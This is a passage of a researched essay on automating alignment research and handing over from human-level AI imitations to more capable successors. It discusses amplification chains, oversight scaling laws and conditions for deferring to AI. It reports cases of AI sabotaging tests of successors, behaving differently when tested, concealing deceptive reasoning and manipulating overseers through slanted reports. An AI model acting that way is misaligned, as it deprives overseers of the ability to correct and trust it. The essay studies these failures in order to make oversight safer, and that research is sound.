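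A few weeks later, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to say the opposite. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and in how quickly they came out. Google released four of them between 13 October and 18 November. He said that people would continue to oversee the process.

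The two statements are compatible. AI can contribute a lot to one family of models without changing the long-term trend, particularly if it takes over work that researchers would otherwise have done at a similar pace. Things may also have changed between September and November. But the October report attributed the unusually good score of one Gemini 4 model to more computing power and organisational investment, and it is the better evidence for now because Kavukcuoglu offered no measurement.

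It is weaker evidence about imitations, because DeepMind's staff still supplied the direction and correction, and faithful copies of them could do the same. Copies would remove that delay, but not the limits that come from computing power.

TasteVal's tasks are mostly ordinary AI research, so the skill they measure could also speed up the arrival of dangerous AI. In what they call a naive extrapolation, Jaffe and Sherburn put their growth rate into an existing forecasting model, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. If it were right, anyone hoping to use human-level AI labour for safety would have about a year and a half less to do so.

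### Research that people can only judge by thinking about it

Every success so far involved a number that the agents could try to raise. Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of research by how people evaluate it. In the easiest kind, they check whether a number went up. In what he calls normal science, they ask whether an experiment was sound and whether a theory fits the data, and they can usually settle disputes with more experiments or with mathematics. In conceptual research, they can only think and argue, and they may never learn who was right.

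Carlsmith classifies research by how people can check it, not by how hard it was to think of. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual breakthrough, but it counts as normal science because astronomers could test it. Much alignment research is also normal science, including studies of when a model pretends to share its developers' aims. Conceptual alignment research includes working out how a future AI might go wrong and making the overall argument that a system is safe to release.

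Developers find it hard to automate work they can't evaluate, because they can't reward good answers they don't recognise, and a system may learn to produce whatever pleases the judges. *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do* raises this worry and then replies to it. In 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano debated how suddenly AI would take off, and many readers couldn't tell who was right. Research by AI might similarly contain many reasonable points that nobody can confirm.

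*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures how often AI systems agree with safety researchers about which of two proposals for experiments is better. Claude wrote all the proposals, and the researchers rated them. At first the researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time. After they discussed their disagreements in pairs, agreement rose to 68%, counting only the judgements they felt strongly about. The final test uses 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed clearly, on which estimated human agreement is 77%. The best AI system, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of these pairs, and most others did hardly better than guessing.

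With so few pairs, each system's score could be off by about 10 points in either direction. The test also treats the researchers' preferences as correct and leaves out the proposals they disagreed on most. Even so, Claude Opus 5, which does well on general tests of AI agents, scored close to chance on this one. Being good at research where results can be clearly scored evidently doesn't guarantee this kind of judgement.

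A faithful imitation of a good safety researcher would close that gap by definition, because it would share the researcher's preferences. This is probably the clearest way in which imitations might be more useful than the systems of 2026. But the 53% figure suggests that the gain may be limited. If Alice and an equally respected colleague disagree about nearly half of all proposals, their copies will too, and running a million of each won't show who is right. The improvement after discussion is more encouraging, since copies could hold such discussions at high speed. Baig and colleagues found that some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, while others arose because someone had misread the proposal.

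Carlsmith sees imitation as one way around the difficulty of judging conceptual work. We often trust research because of who did it, without checking every step. If training an AI on enough work by Bob, a top researcher, made it reliably act like him, people could trust its answers even when they couldn't check them. Developers could test the AI on questions where they know what Bob would say. Carlsmith calls this a fast path to an automated alignment researcher, but thinks it is very much an open question whether it would work, partly because there may be too little of Bob's work to learn from.

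Carlsmith's main proposal, which doesn't depend on imitation, is to automate experimental alignment research first, then use a huge amount of it to find better ways of judging conceptual research. For example, AI researchers could test whether debates between two AIs help people correctly answer questions they couldn't otherwise judge. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build human-level automated alignment researchers without major untestable conceptual advances, though he expects a safe superintelligence to need them.

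The experiments fit the first half of this plan well. Claude made rapid progress wherever success was scored, and AI did worse in TASTE and when Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method. The second half is almost untested. The April study was a small start, because a good way for a weak model to supervise a strong one could help people train AI on work that is hard to judge. The study's best method has not yet worked on a production model.

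### Wentworth's ignorant client

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, thinks that people who plan to hand alignment research to AI have overlooked the main obstacle, their own limited understanding of the problem. *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (Wentworth, 2023) begins with a comic video in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular, some of them in green ink. The expert tries to explain that this is impossible, but the client concludes that it is possible in principle. Someone who doesn't understand a problem can't ask for the right thing and may not recognise it if they get it.

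Wentworth gives the example of a language model that only predicts text. Someone asks it whether people will be happy with the results of its plan, and it predicts the text that would usually follow such a question on the internet. A colleague examines the network and sees that it isn't deceptive, so their boss decides to trust the answer, even though the answer was never an assessment of the plan. Wentworth thinks many people would notice this particular mistake and expects the real ones to be subtler.

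He adds that clients who lack expertise also can't choose an expert. With AI, the choice is which character to train or prompt the system to play, and a person who can't tell good alignment research from bad may pick one that is confident but incompetent. The worst problem is that the client may never notice the mistake, and so can't fix it. Better software could prevent some misunderstandings, but its designers would need to know which mistakes to guard against. Wentworth therefore mainly advises people to learn more about aligning AI much cleverer than themselves, and he thinks even partial understanding would help.

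A reviewer of the essay replied, as Christiano did to Yudkowsky, that checking is easier than inventing. If this were mostly false, the reviewer added, someone who had solved alignment would find it no easier to persuade people than someone who hadn't. The reviewer still thought that a careless laboratory might confidently follow bad advice from its own AI, and that outsourcing would be reasonable only for people who moved slowly and examined each proposal at length.

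The experiments count against a simple version of Wentworth's argument. The developers didn't need to know how to correct sycophancy to get a better method from Claude, because they could use a benchmark to tell which methods worked. The developers' own research ideas didn't help the agents. And by testing the April method on Claude Sonnet 4, the developers found that it failed there.

But the human researchers put their expertise into the benchmarks. They had to know that a method should pass several different tests, that one test should stay hidden, and that an agent might rerun a program until it got lucky. A client who had asked only for a high score on a single benchmark would have got it from a method that didn't generalise. Anthropic itself suggests that the main bottleneck in alignment research could shift from producing ideas to evaluating them, which is close to what Wentworth said.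 No experiment of this kind could show how many faults the researchers failed to think of.

Assuming that the imitations are trustworthy removes part of Wentworth's worry. A copy of Alice wouldn't hide a problem to please her client, and other copies of her could act as the client by setting the questions and judging the answers. They would know as much as the best living researchers. Wentworth would reply that this isn't enough, because he doubts anyone will soon be a real expert on aligning AI much smarter than people. In 2023 he also thought that by the time researchers had such an AI to test their ideas on, it would probably be too late. Since then AI has overtaken people in mathematics without a catastrophe, so researchers can now study how to supervise a system that is better than they are at something. Mathematics is an unusually easy case, though, because a computer can check the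 proofs.

### What would show that human-level labour is enough

The studies so far show that human-level labour can reduce known faults quickly. Showing that it can make real progress on alignment would require reducing faults that nobody had in mind. Suppose agents finalise their methods in January, and a separate group spends the next six months inventing new tests and putting the models trained with those methods through more reinforcement learning. If these models still behave better in July than models that had only the usual training, the agents have found something general. If scores keep rising on the old benchmarks but not on new ones, more of the same labour won't help much.

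Varying the workers' ability would also help. Researchers could give the same alignment problem to systems that score 0.3, 1 and 3 on TasteVal, let the weaker ones run longer or in greater numbers, and compare the results on new tests. If the systems scoring 1 eventually caught up with those scoring 3, human-level labour would look sufficient for that problem. If they never did, however long they ran, that would support Yudkowsky's view that some problems need better thinkers and not just more of them.

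For conceptual work, Carlsmith suggests several experiments that use problems with known answers. Developers could train an AI without some recent results in a difficult field, such as string theory, and ask physicists from other fields to rediscover them with its help. If they succeed, non-experts can get good research from an expert AI. Researchers could also plant subtle errors in philosophical arguments and see whether AI helps people find errors they had missed. Safety arguments would make a better test than philosophical ones, particularly if the planted errors included some that had fooled experts before.

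A prediction that came true would be stronger evidence than agreement among experts, who can share a mistake. Agents might work out from theory that a certain kind of training will produce a hidden fault once models reach some level of ability, at a time when most researchers doubt it. If several such predictions proved right, and the agents had also said in advance how to prevent the faults, it would be hard to deny that they understood something about alignment.

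None of these tests would show that an imitator could do the research. To test that, researchers would have to repeat the August study with a system trained only to predict human behaviour, preferably that of one person with a good record in the field. They could give it the same chips, literature and benchmarks, and as much time as it needed. If it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, the reinforcement learning would have added speed and reliability, which an owner willing to wait could partly replace by running more copies.

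## Handing over to more capable successors

Unless a lasting ban stopped everyone from building more capable AI, human-level imitations would eventually slow down any project that relied on them. People already slow down AI work in this way. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, cites Anthropic's figure that its Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. If imitations ten times as fast as people gave that input, waiting would take up only about 29% of a session. But if the AI they supervised also became ten times faster, the figure would return to 80%, and the developer would again have a strong reason to stop using the imitations.

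To take over safely, a successor has to behave well on more than its predecessors' tasks. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a critique of Christiano's scheme, points out that alignment usually depends on the situation. For example, a spam filter is harmless as long as it has no other influence over who sends or receives messages. Let T[n] be the tasks that system n carries out, and P[n] the actions open to it. Making system n+1 safe on T[n] with P[n] is fairly easy, but a useful successor has to be safe on T[n+1] with P[n+1], which include new tasks and new actions.

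A reader of one handoff proposal compared such a handover to putting a kind musician in charge of a national economy. If the musician made terrible decisions, nobody would conclude that the kindness had been fake, because the job required skills the musician had never needed to show. Imitations of Alice would have the same difficulty judging a successor, because they want it for work that they can't do or fully check.

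### A group that trains its own replacement

Christiano's amplification and distillation builds each new system from a group of its predecessors:

1. A careful person, or an imitation of one, receives a question that is too hard for the current system and breaks it into parts.
2. Copies of the current system answer the parts, and the person combines their answers.
3. Developers collect many such questions with the group's answers, then train a new system to give the same answers by itself, much faster.
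4. Copies of the new system replace the old ones in the group, which can then take on harder questions.

In symbols,

A[n+1] = Distil( Amplify( H, A[n] ) )

where H is the person and A[n] is the nth system. Amplification makes the answers better but slower, and distillation makes them fast again. If developers distil by pure imitation learning, the result is an imitation of an organisation instead of an imitation of a person.

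The gains could be rapid. In Christiano's 2016 outline, the system answers in one second and the group has a day for each question. By consulting the system one question at a time, the group could draw on up to 86,400 answers, or a full day of the system's work, for a single reply. If distillation lost nothing, the next system would give replies of that quality in one second. After another round, a one-second reply could draw on 86,400 days of the original system's work, or about 237 years.

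Christiano calls a system reachable if a series of such rounds leads to it, with each new system no better than the group it imitates. He uses the word "obstruction" for a dividing line that no group can cross. In his artificial example, a person receives a series of signals, one per second, and their brain gives a yes-or-no answer to the series. There is no other way to find the answer. If each copy of the person works for N seconds, no number of copies can find the answer for a series of N+1 signals. Yudkowsky's challenge about copies that last a day would be a real obstruction if a single mind needs more than a day to understand some subjects.

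In 2025 Josh Clymer, an AI safety researcher, described a version with much longer working periods, using Yudkowsky as the example. Developers begin with an imitation that stays faithful for three months of work. Several copies work together to produce what Yudkowsky would have produced in six months, then use that output to create and check an imitation that stays faithful for six months. Ten doublings would turn three months into 256 years.

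One commenter objected that many three-month copies can't always replace one six-month copy, because some thinking has to happen in sequence. The commenter added that Ought, a research group, had tried roughly this with people years earlier and that it "did not work at all". Clymer conceded that his scheme was probably very inefficient and said he had chosen it because it was easy to discuss. He expects developers to instead train successors mostly on tasks with checkable answers. In that case, successors would stop being imitations early in the chain, and their safety would no longer come from resembling a trusted person.

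The group might also become harmful without anyone intending it. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* describes a hypothetical case in which H asks several copies for a plan and stops as soon as one looks good. The next system then learns to produce whatever wins H's approval fastest. After a few more rounds, the system may be extremely good at persuading H. H would struggle to notice this, because H relies on the same copies to summarise the evidence.

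Another danger raised in the critique is that someone early in the chain may doubt the judgement of the people who will run the later stages, and may slant a report to steer them towards what seems the right decision. Even conscientious people sometimes do this at work, so faithful imitations of them might too. Distillation would then pass the habit on to every later system.

A defender of Christiano replied that the scheme needs each system to pass on corrigibility, not a full set of human values. Corrigibility here means trying to help the users and keeping them in control. A corrigible system would help people find its faults, including faults in its corrigibility. The defender thought that systems might learn corrigibility more easily than human values, and that small errors might do less harm, but warned that the advantage might not be real.

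### A different kind of AI

The imitations could instead design a successor that doesn't imitate anyone. They would develop training methods, test each one on small models by trying hard to make those models misbehave, and scale up only the methods that passed. This avoids the usefulness ceiling altogether. But nobody could argue that the successor is safe because it resembles Alice, so the case for its safety would depend entirely on the tests.

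Existing tests are not good enough to establish that a successor is aligned. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment evaluations recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. AI systems have also become better at recognising tests and behaving differently in them. Honest imitations could run far more tests than people can, but more tests with the same weakness would not help much.

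Clymer and a commenter disagreed about what developers should do when a test reveals deceptive reasoning. The commenter thought that training the model to pass the test would mostly teach it to hide the reasoning. Clymer suggested training with one detection tool and holding back a second to check whether the deception was gone. The commenter replied that developers still mostly wouldn't know whether they had removed the problem or only the sign of it. Both agreed that progress would take constant suspicion of one's own results, a quality that imitations of the right researchers would have.

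The successor may also think in concepts that the imitations lack. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* compares people in this position to a dog whose owners ask it whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey. The dog can show what it wants for dinner, but it can't give useful advice about countries, and a million faster copies of it couldn't either.

The imitations might try to make each system preserve its principles in the next. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which discusses guarantees the United States could give about its AI, considers a rule under which system n refuses to help build system n+1 unless the new system carries the same guarantee. According to the paper, this behaviour would probably be harder to maintain over many generations than in a single system. The paper also notes a conflict with ordinary safety practice, because a system that firmly protects its principles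 is harder to correct if they turn out to be wrong.

A flaw could spread by the same path. Pistillo and colleagues describe a "misalignment cycle", in which misaligned AI agents influence the training of their successors and sabotage the tests that should catch the problem. Trustworthy imitations wouldn't start such a cycle on purpose, but they would eventually hand the building and testing to successors, and the first successor with a serious hidden flaw could start one.

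### Imitations that improve themselves

Imitations that improved themselves would have to trust more capable versions of themselves, and Wyeth's plan still lacks a theory of how they could. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* connects this problem to Vingean uncertainty, named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Nobody can predict exactly what a much cleverer agent will do, because anyone who could would be just as clever.

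People can sometimes trust a better reasoner whose choices they can't predict. A club chess player doesn't know which moves a grandmaster will make but can predict that the grandmaster will win. That prediction depends on knowing that the grandmaster is trying to win, though, and an imitation that has just rewritten part of its own mind can't assume it knows its new aims.

Formal proof would not fully solve the problem of trusting a successor. Suppose an imitation reasons in a formal system and tries to prove that everything its improved version proves is true. By Löb's theorem, if a system strong enough for arithmetic can prove "if P is provable in this system, then P is true", it can already prove P. A system that could prove that conditional for every statement could therefore prove every statement, including false ones. So the imitation can't prove that everything a successor proves is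 true if the successor uses the same axioms, let alone stronger ones.

Imitations could rely on ordinary evidence instead of such proofs, as we do when deciding whether to trust a colleague. They might change one thing at a time, such as the size of their working memory, and keep an unmodified copy for comparison. If the new version reached a surprising conclusion, it could explain its reasons to the old one. This should work for modest changes, but after enough of them the original would no longer understand the explanations and would have to rely on intermediate versions whose explanations it could understand.

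### Whether the gap is always small

Christiano's case for optimism is that no system ever has to judge one far above its own level. He argued in a 2017 exchange with Yudkowsky that before anyone tries to build an aligned AI with an IQ of 200, they can build one with an IQ of 199. Training raises a network's ability almost continuously, so the smartest aligned system should always be close in ability to the one developers are training. Developers would need to preserve alignment at each step rather than suddenly add it to something extremely powerful. He said this didn't make the problem easy.

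Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, guessed Yudkowsky would reply that an aligned AI with an IQ of 199 would be very useful for building the next one, but that people are unlikely to get it. Even the first and dumbest system in the chain would need a learning method so powerful that dangerous aims could develop inside it. A series of aligned systems imitating one another would also probably be too slow to compete. Unless people coordinated to an unlikely degree, someone else would build the more intelligent AI directly.

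Christiano answered that the first system in his chain would be less capable than a person and similar to the AI of the time, so anyone who thought the first step impossible should be able to say what current systems could not do. He also gave AlphaGo Zero as evidence that such a chain could be competitive. AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games by repeatedly using search to improve on its network's choice of moves, then training the network to imitate the improved choices.

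AlphaGo Zero shows that a chain of imitators can go far beyond human ability. But each generation learned from game results that reliably measured its strength, because the rules of Go determine who wins. A chain of alignment researchers would have no such reliable test of its ability.

If we assume that the first imitations are trustworthy, that answers Shlegeris's point about the first step, but his point about competition becomes harder to answer. The gap Christiano describes is between the best aligned system and its successor, while the danger comes from the best system anywhere. A team that began in 2026 with perfect human-level imitations would already be behind AI that proves theorems no person could prove. The team could try to catch up in small steps, but it would need many of them, and larger steps would give up the advantage of a small gap.

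Handing over in a chain of small steps doesn't guarantee safety either. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) treated oversight of a stronger AI by a weaker one as a contest, with Elo ratings as in chess. They tested language models in four games, where the overseer had to identify a lying player in the party game Mafia, judge a debate, find a hidden fault in a program, or stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story.

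They then calculated the chance that a whole chain would succeed if each system that passed oversight became the overseer of the next. For a total gap of 400 rating points and the best number of steps, the chance was 51.7% in the debate game, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in the programming game and 9.4% in the escape game. Larger gaps lowered the chance of success.

A simplified version of the model shows why more steps may not help. Suppose an overseer beats a system of equal ability 10 times in 11, but only half the time when the system is 400 points ahead.

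| Number of steps | Gap at each step | Chance that one step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 points | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 200 points | 76% | 58% |
| 4 | 100 points | 85% | 52% |
| 10 | 40 points | 89% | 31% |

Two steps are better than one, but ten are much worse, because even the smallest step carries a 9% risk. Christiano's argument works only if the risk falls faster than the size of the step. If crossing a tenth of the gap carried a hundredth of the risk, crossing the whole gap in ten steps would carry about a tenth of the risk of crossing it in one.

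Engels and colleagues studied systems that were trying to defeat their overseers. A successor built by honest imitations might not try to defeat its overseers, in which case the risk at each step could be far lower than in these games. The risk probably wouldn't fall to zero as the steps got smaller, because every new round of training is a chance to make a mistake.

### A chain of ten generations

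Suppose each of ten generations keeps the wanted property with a probability of 0.95 if the one before it did. The chance that the last one still has it is

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

At 0.99 per step it is 0.90, and a 99% chance over the whole chain would take about 0.999 per step.

Testing each new system before the next step can make the chain much more likely to succeed. Suppose a new system has a 5% chance of being flawed, and a test catches four out of five flawed systems and never rejects a good one. If the makers start again whenever a system fails the test, only about 1% of the systems they accept will be flawed. The chain's chance of success rises from 0.60 to 0.90. With a second test that catches four out of five of the remaining flawed systems, it reaches 0.98.

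But if the second test has the same blind spots as the first, it catches nothing new and the chance stays at 0.90. A million copies of Alice might all miss the same flaw, and one of them may have caused it. Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in automated research to be more correlated than errors in human research, because the agents share weights, training and data. Clymer similarly worries that a single piece of philosophy could persuade every copy and change the values of the whole population. This is another reason to copy many different people, and to have a system checked by imitations of people who did not work on it.

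Shared causes of failure can also make the simple calculation too pessimistic. Suppose the only risk is a 5% chance that the training method rests on a false assumption, which would ruin every generation. The chain then has a 95% chance of success however long it is. If the first generation turned out well, there would be little reason to worry about the later ones. The risk would grow with the number of generations only if each one brought new dangers.

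The calculation also assumes that a lost property is never regained. Clymer compares alignment to a ball in a bowl, which rolls back to the middle after a small push. Suppose each generation has a 5% chance of acquiring a flaw, and any flawed generation has a 50% chance of building a successor without it. The tenth generation then has a 91% chance of being free of the flaw. The comparison fits flaws that a system would want to correct, such as overconfidence, but not flaws that a system wants to keep and hide from the others. Clymer doesn't know whether the comparison holds in practice.

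### Conditions for deferring to AI

Clymer would judge a handoff against the realistic alternative, which is to continue with human oversight, and not against perfect safety. People leak secrets and make mistakes, so removing them could sometimes reduce the danger. He proposes two conditions, which together would be enough:

- The AI is more capable than the people it replaces at everything that matters for the task.
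- It is at least as trustworthy as they are, and will stay that way until the task is finished.

He thinks developers could test the first condition much as employers assess applicants, by talking to the AI and watching it work. They could also remove a year or two of research from its training data and see whether it reaches the same results. He expects the second condition to be harder, and suggests that developers could gather evidence that the AI isn't faking good behaviour. They could also make agents watch one another, so that none could misbehave unless many did so together, or reward agents for exposing misconduct.

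Clymer also suggests using imitation directly, by training a system to simulate particular members of the developer's safety team. The simulated researchers would spend the equivalent of several years studying whether to hand over to some other AI. If the simulations are faithful, he argues, the developer should accept their conclusion, because the real team would have reached the same one. People could check samples of the record by asking whether the researchers had considered a particular objection and reading the part where they did. The conclusion would still depend on the quality of the team's judgement.

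*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, discusses what developers should do if they have to hand over to AI in a hurry. In such a handoff, AI does almost all the work of building its successors, protects against outside dangers and chooses the strategy. The AI must not be secretly working against people, must have good judgement on questions where feedback is poor or absent, and must keep its values through the equivalent of decades of work.

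Redwood doesn't expect the first such AI to be perfect. It hopes for a "Basin of Good Deference", in which an AI is aligned, wise and competent enough to build successors that are more so. Redwood is fairly confident that something like this basin exists, but doesn't know how good an AI has to be to be in it.

Redwood suggests, as a baseline, that the result should be as acceptable as if a group of relatively virtuous safety researchers were doing the work. Its example is a diverse group of emulated human minds. Trustworthy imitations of many careful researchers would come close to this by definition. So if the imitations are as good as we have assumed, the handoff from people to imitations should be easier than the handoff from imitations to their own successor, which would have to meet the same standard without being a copy of anyone.

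Imitations would be well suited to running the tests Redwood proposes. One is to train an AI under deliberately weak supervision, then use better supervision to see how much worse its behaviour became. If the effect is small, it may also be small when the AI goes beyond the best supervision available. Another is a trial project that lasts perhaps a fifth as long as the real task. An AI that works at 50 times human speed would do about four years of human work in a month's trial, and people might need years to check it. Imitations running at 100 times human speed could do four years of checking in about two weeks, but they would still struggle with any part that depended on ideas they couldn't follow.

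Yudkowsky thinks such proposals avoid the central problem. He asked Clymer how people who can't tell good alignment arguments from bad ones could train an AI to produce good ones. Clymer answered that the AI should learn how people improve their opinions over time, not just repeat their current opinions. Yudkowsky compared the plan to people with an IQ of 60 controlling people with an IQ of 80, who control people with an IQ of 100, and so on. Clymer accepted the comparison if "controlling" was changed to "creating", because he wants each generation to trust the next rather than restrain it. Yudkowsky also doubted that anyone could train a system to play him convincingly without it becoming dangerous. This doubt challenges the assumption that the imitations are trustworthy, but his question about judgement applies even if they are.

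Researchers are far from agreeing on when it would make sense to start recursive self-improvement. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* describes a working group that met in October 2026 to decide this. One member declined to take part because he couldn't imagine a reasonable list of conditions. The others listed conditions in a spreadsheet, including better computer security, a deep understanding of alignment, and assurance that AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes. Vincent Conitzer, who wrote the paper and took part in the group, thinks the suggestions varied so much because the members had different outcomes in mind.

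### Handing over early or waiting

Redwood recommends handing over to AI that is only slightly above the minimum ability for the job, roughly the level of top human experts. More capable AI is harder to supervise and more likely to deceive people successfully. Greater speed is a weak reason to wait for more capable AI. Suppose preparation takes six months, and a successor at the recommended level would then need one month to make the situation safe. A successor that worked 25 times as fast would save less than one month of the seven-month total.

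Redwood also warns that developers may put off a handoff because it sounds frightening, while they keep training more powerful models, which sounds normal but may be more dangerous. This suggests that imitations should hand over to something only a little better than themselves and let it decide the next step.

The best date for the handover depends on how much more preparation would improve it and how much time the successor needs afterwards. Suppose a team has 12 months before a rival builds a dangerous AI. If the team handed over immediately, the successor would have a 40% chance of being disastrously flawed, and every three months of preparation would halve that risk. A sound successor with only one month left would have a 50% chance of failing to prevent a catastrophe, and each extra month would halve that risk.

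| Months before handing over | Successor is flawed | Sound successor runs out of time | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 0.02% | 60% |
| 3 | 20% | 0.2% | 80% |
| 6 | 10% | 2% | 89% |
| 9 | 5% | 13% | 83% |
| 11 | 3% | 50% | 48% |

The best time to hand over is after about seven months. If each halving of the successor's risk took three months instead of one, the team should hand over after about four months, and its chance of success would be only 71%. These figures are invented, and a real team wouldn't know its own figures. Redwood guesses that a well-prepared AI with perhaps a month's lead would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks. That would favour spending most of the time on preparation.

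Trustworthy imitations would make each month of preparation more productive. If they tripled the pace in this example, the best time to hand over would be earlier, at about five months, and the chance of success would rise to 98%. If a ban removed the deadline, the team could wait much longer, though people would keep dying of diseases that a more capable AI might cure.

The team could also hand over work to the successor in stages, starting with work that the imitations can check, then moving to work they can check only in part, while both groups study whether to continue. Waiting has little value if this trial would reveal any remaining faults before they did harm, but much more if the likely faults would stay hidden until the successor had real power.

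Developers may hand over without ever choosing a date. Pistillo and colleagues divide AI development into doing the work, reviewing it, and deciding on direction and release. They report that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The company's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of AI activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. Senior staff still decide which models to train and release, but AI companies expect to automate the whole process in 2027 or 2028.

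Excellent judgement about timing helps only if someone acts on it. Redwood notes that a company might rely on AI for almost everything and still reject its advice to slow down, because the leaders accept more risk or think the AI is biased towards safety. Even if a million imitations of Alice agreed that their successor wasn't ready, their owner could still put it in charge.
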